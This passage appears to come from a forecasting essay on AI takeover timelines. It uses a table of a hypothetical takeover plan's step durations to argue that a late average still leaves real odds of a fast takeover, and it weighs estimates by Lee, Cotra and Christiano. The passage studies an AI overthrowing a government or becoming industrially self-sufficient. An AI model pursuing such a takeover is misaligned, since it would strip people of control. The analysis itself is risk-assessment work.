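These revisions concern research, and they make the scenario's 2027 dates look less premature than they did in early 2026. They give no reason to shorten the 30 months that follow, because METR did not measure how fast an AI could build factories. If anything, they make the industrial stage a larger share of the remaining uncertainty for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

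### Why a late average doesn't rule out a fast takeover

Even if a scenario's date is earlier than the average, the danger of a fast takeover may be no smaller than the scenario's writers think. The example plan shows why, and the table compares four versions of it.

| Version of the plan | Mean (months) | Chance of finishing within 12 months | Chance of finishing within 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
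| Every step takes exactly its most likely time | 13 | 0% | 100% |
| One uncertain branch and the joint step | 15.25 | 31% | 56% |
| Three uncertain branches and the joint step | 18.3 | 11% | 32% |
| The same, but all steps always run fast or slow together | 15.25 | 25% | 75% |

In the first version, the takeover always takes 13 months, so nobody would need to prepare for a faster one. Making the three branches and the joint step uncertain raises the mean by more than five months, but it also creates an 11 percent chance that the plan takes a year or less. The 13-month estimate was therefore too early as an average, but people who relied on it to decide when to prepare could have been too late.

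The second and fourth versions have the same mean but quite different odds of finishing within 13 months. So the likelihood of a fast takeover depends on more than the mean. It also depends on how widely the step durations vary, how many branches have to finish, and whether those branches share delays.

Some criticisms of a scenario do lower the odds of a fast takeover. If a forecaster models one branch but the plan needs three, correcting this lowers the chance of finishing within 13 months from 56 to 32 percent. Showing that a necessary step has a minimum duration would lower the odds even more, because it would rule out every total time below that minimum. Lee's argument that full self-sufficiency has less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years is a criticism of this kind, and it contradicts Cotra's forecast for the same event.

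Lee's figure doesn't contradict Christiano's 10 percent for a takeover within one year, because the two estimates have different end events. An AI might overthrow a government long before it could run a copper mine without people. To argue that Christiano's figure is too high, a critic would have to show that overthrowing a government also depends on something slow, such as a large robot workforce, or that AI is unlikely to become capable enough within the year.
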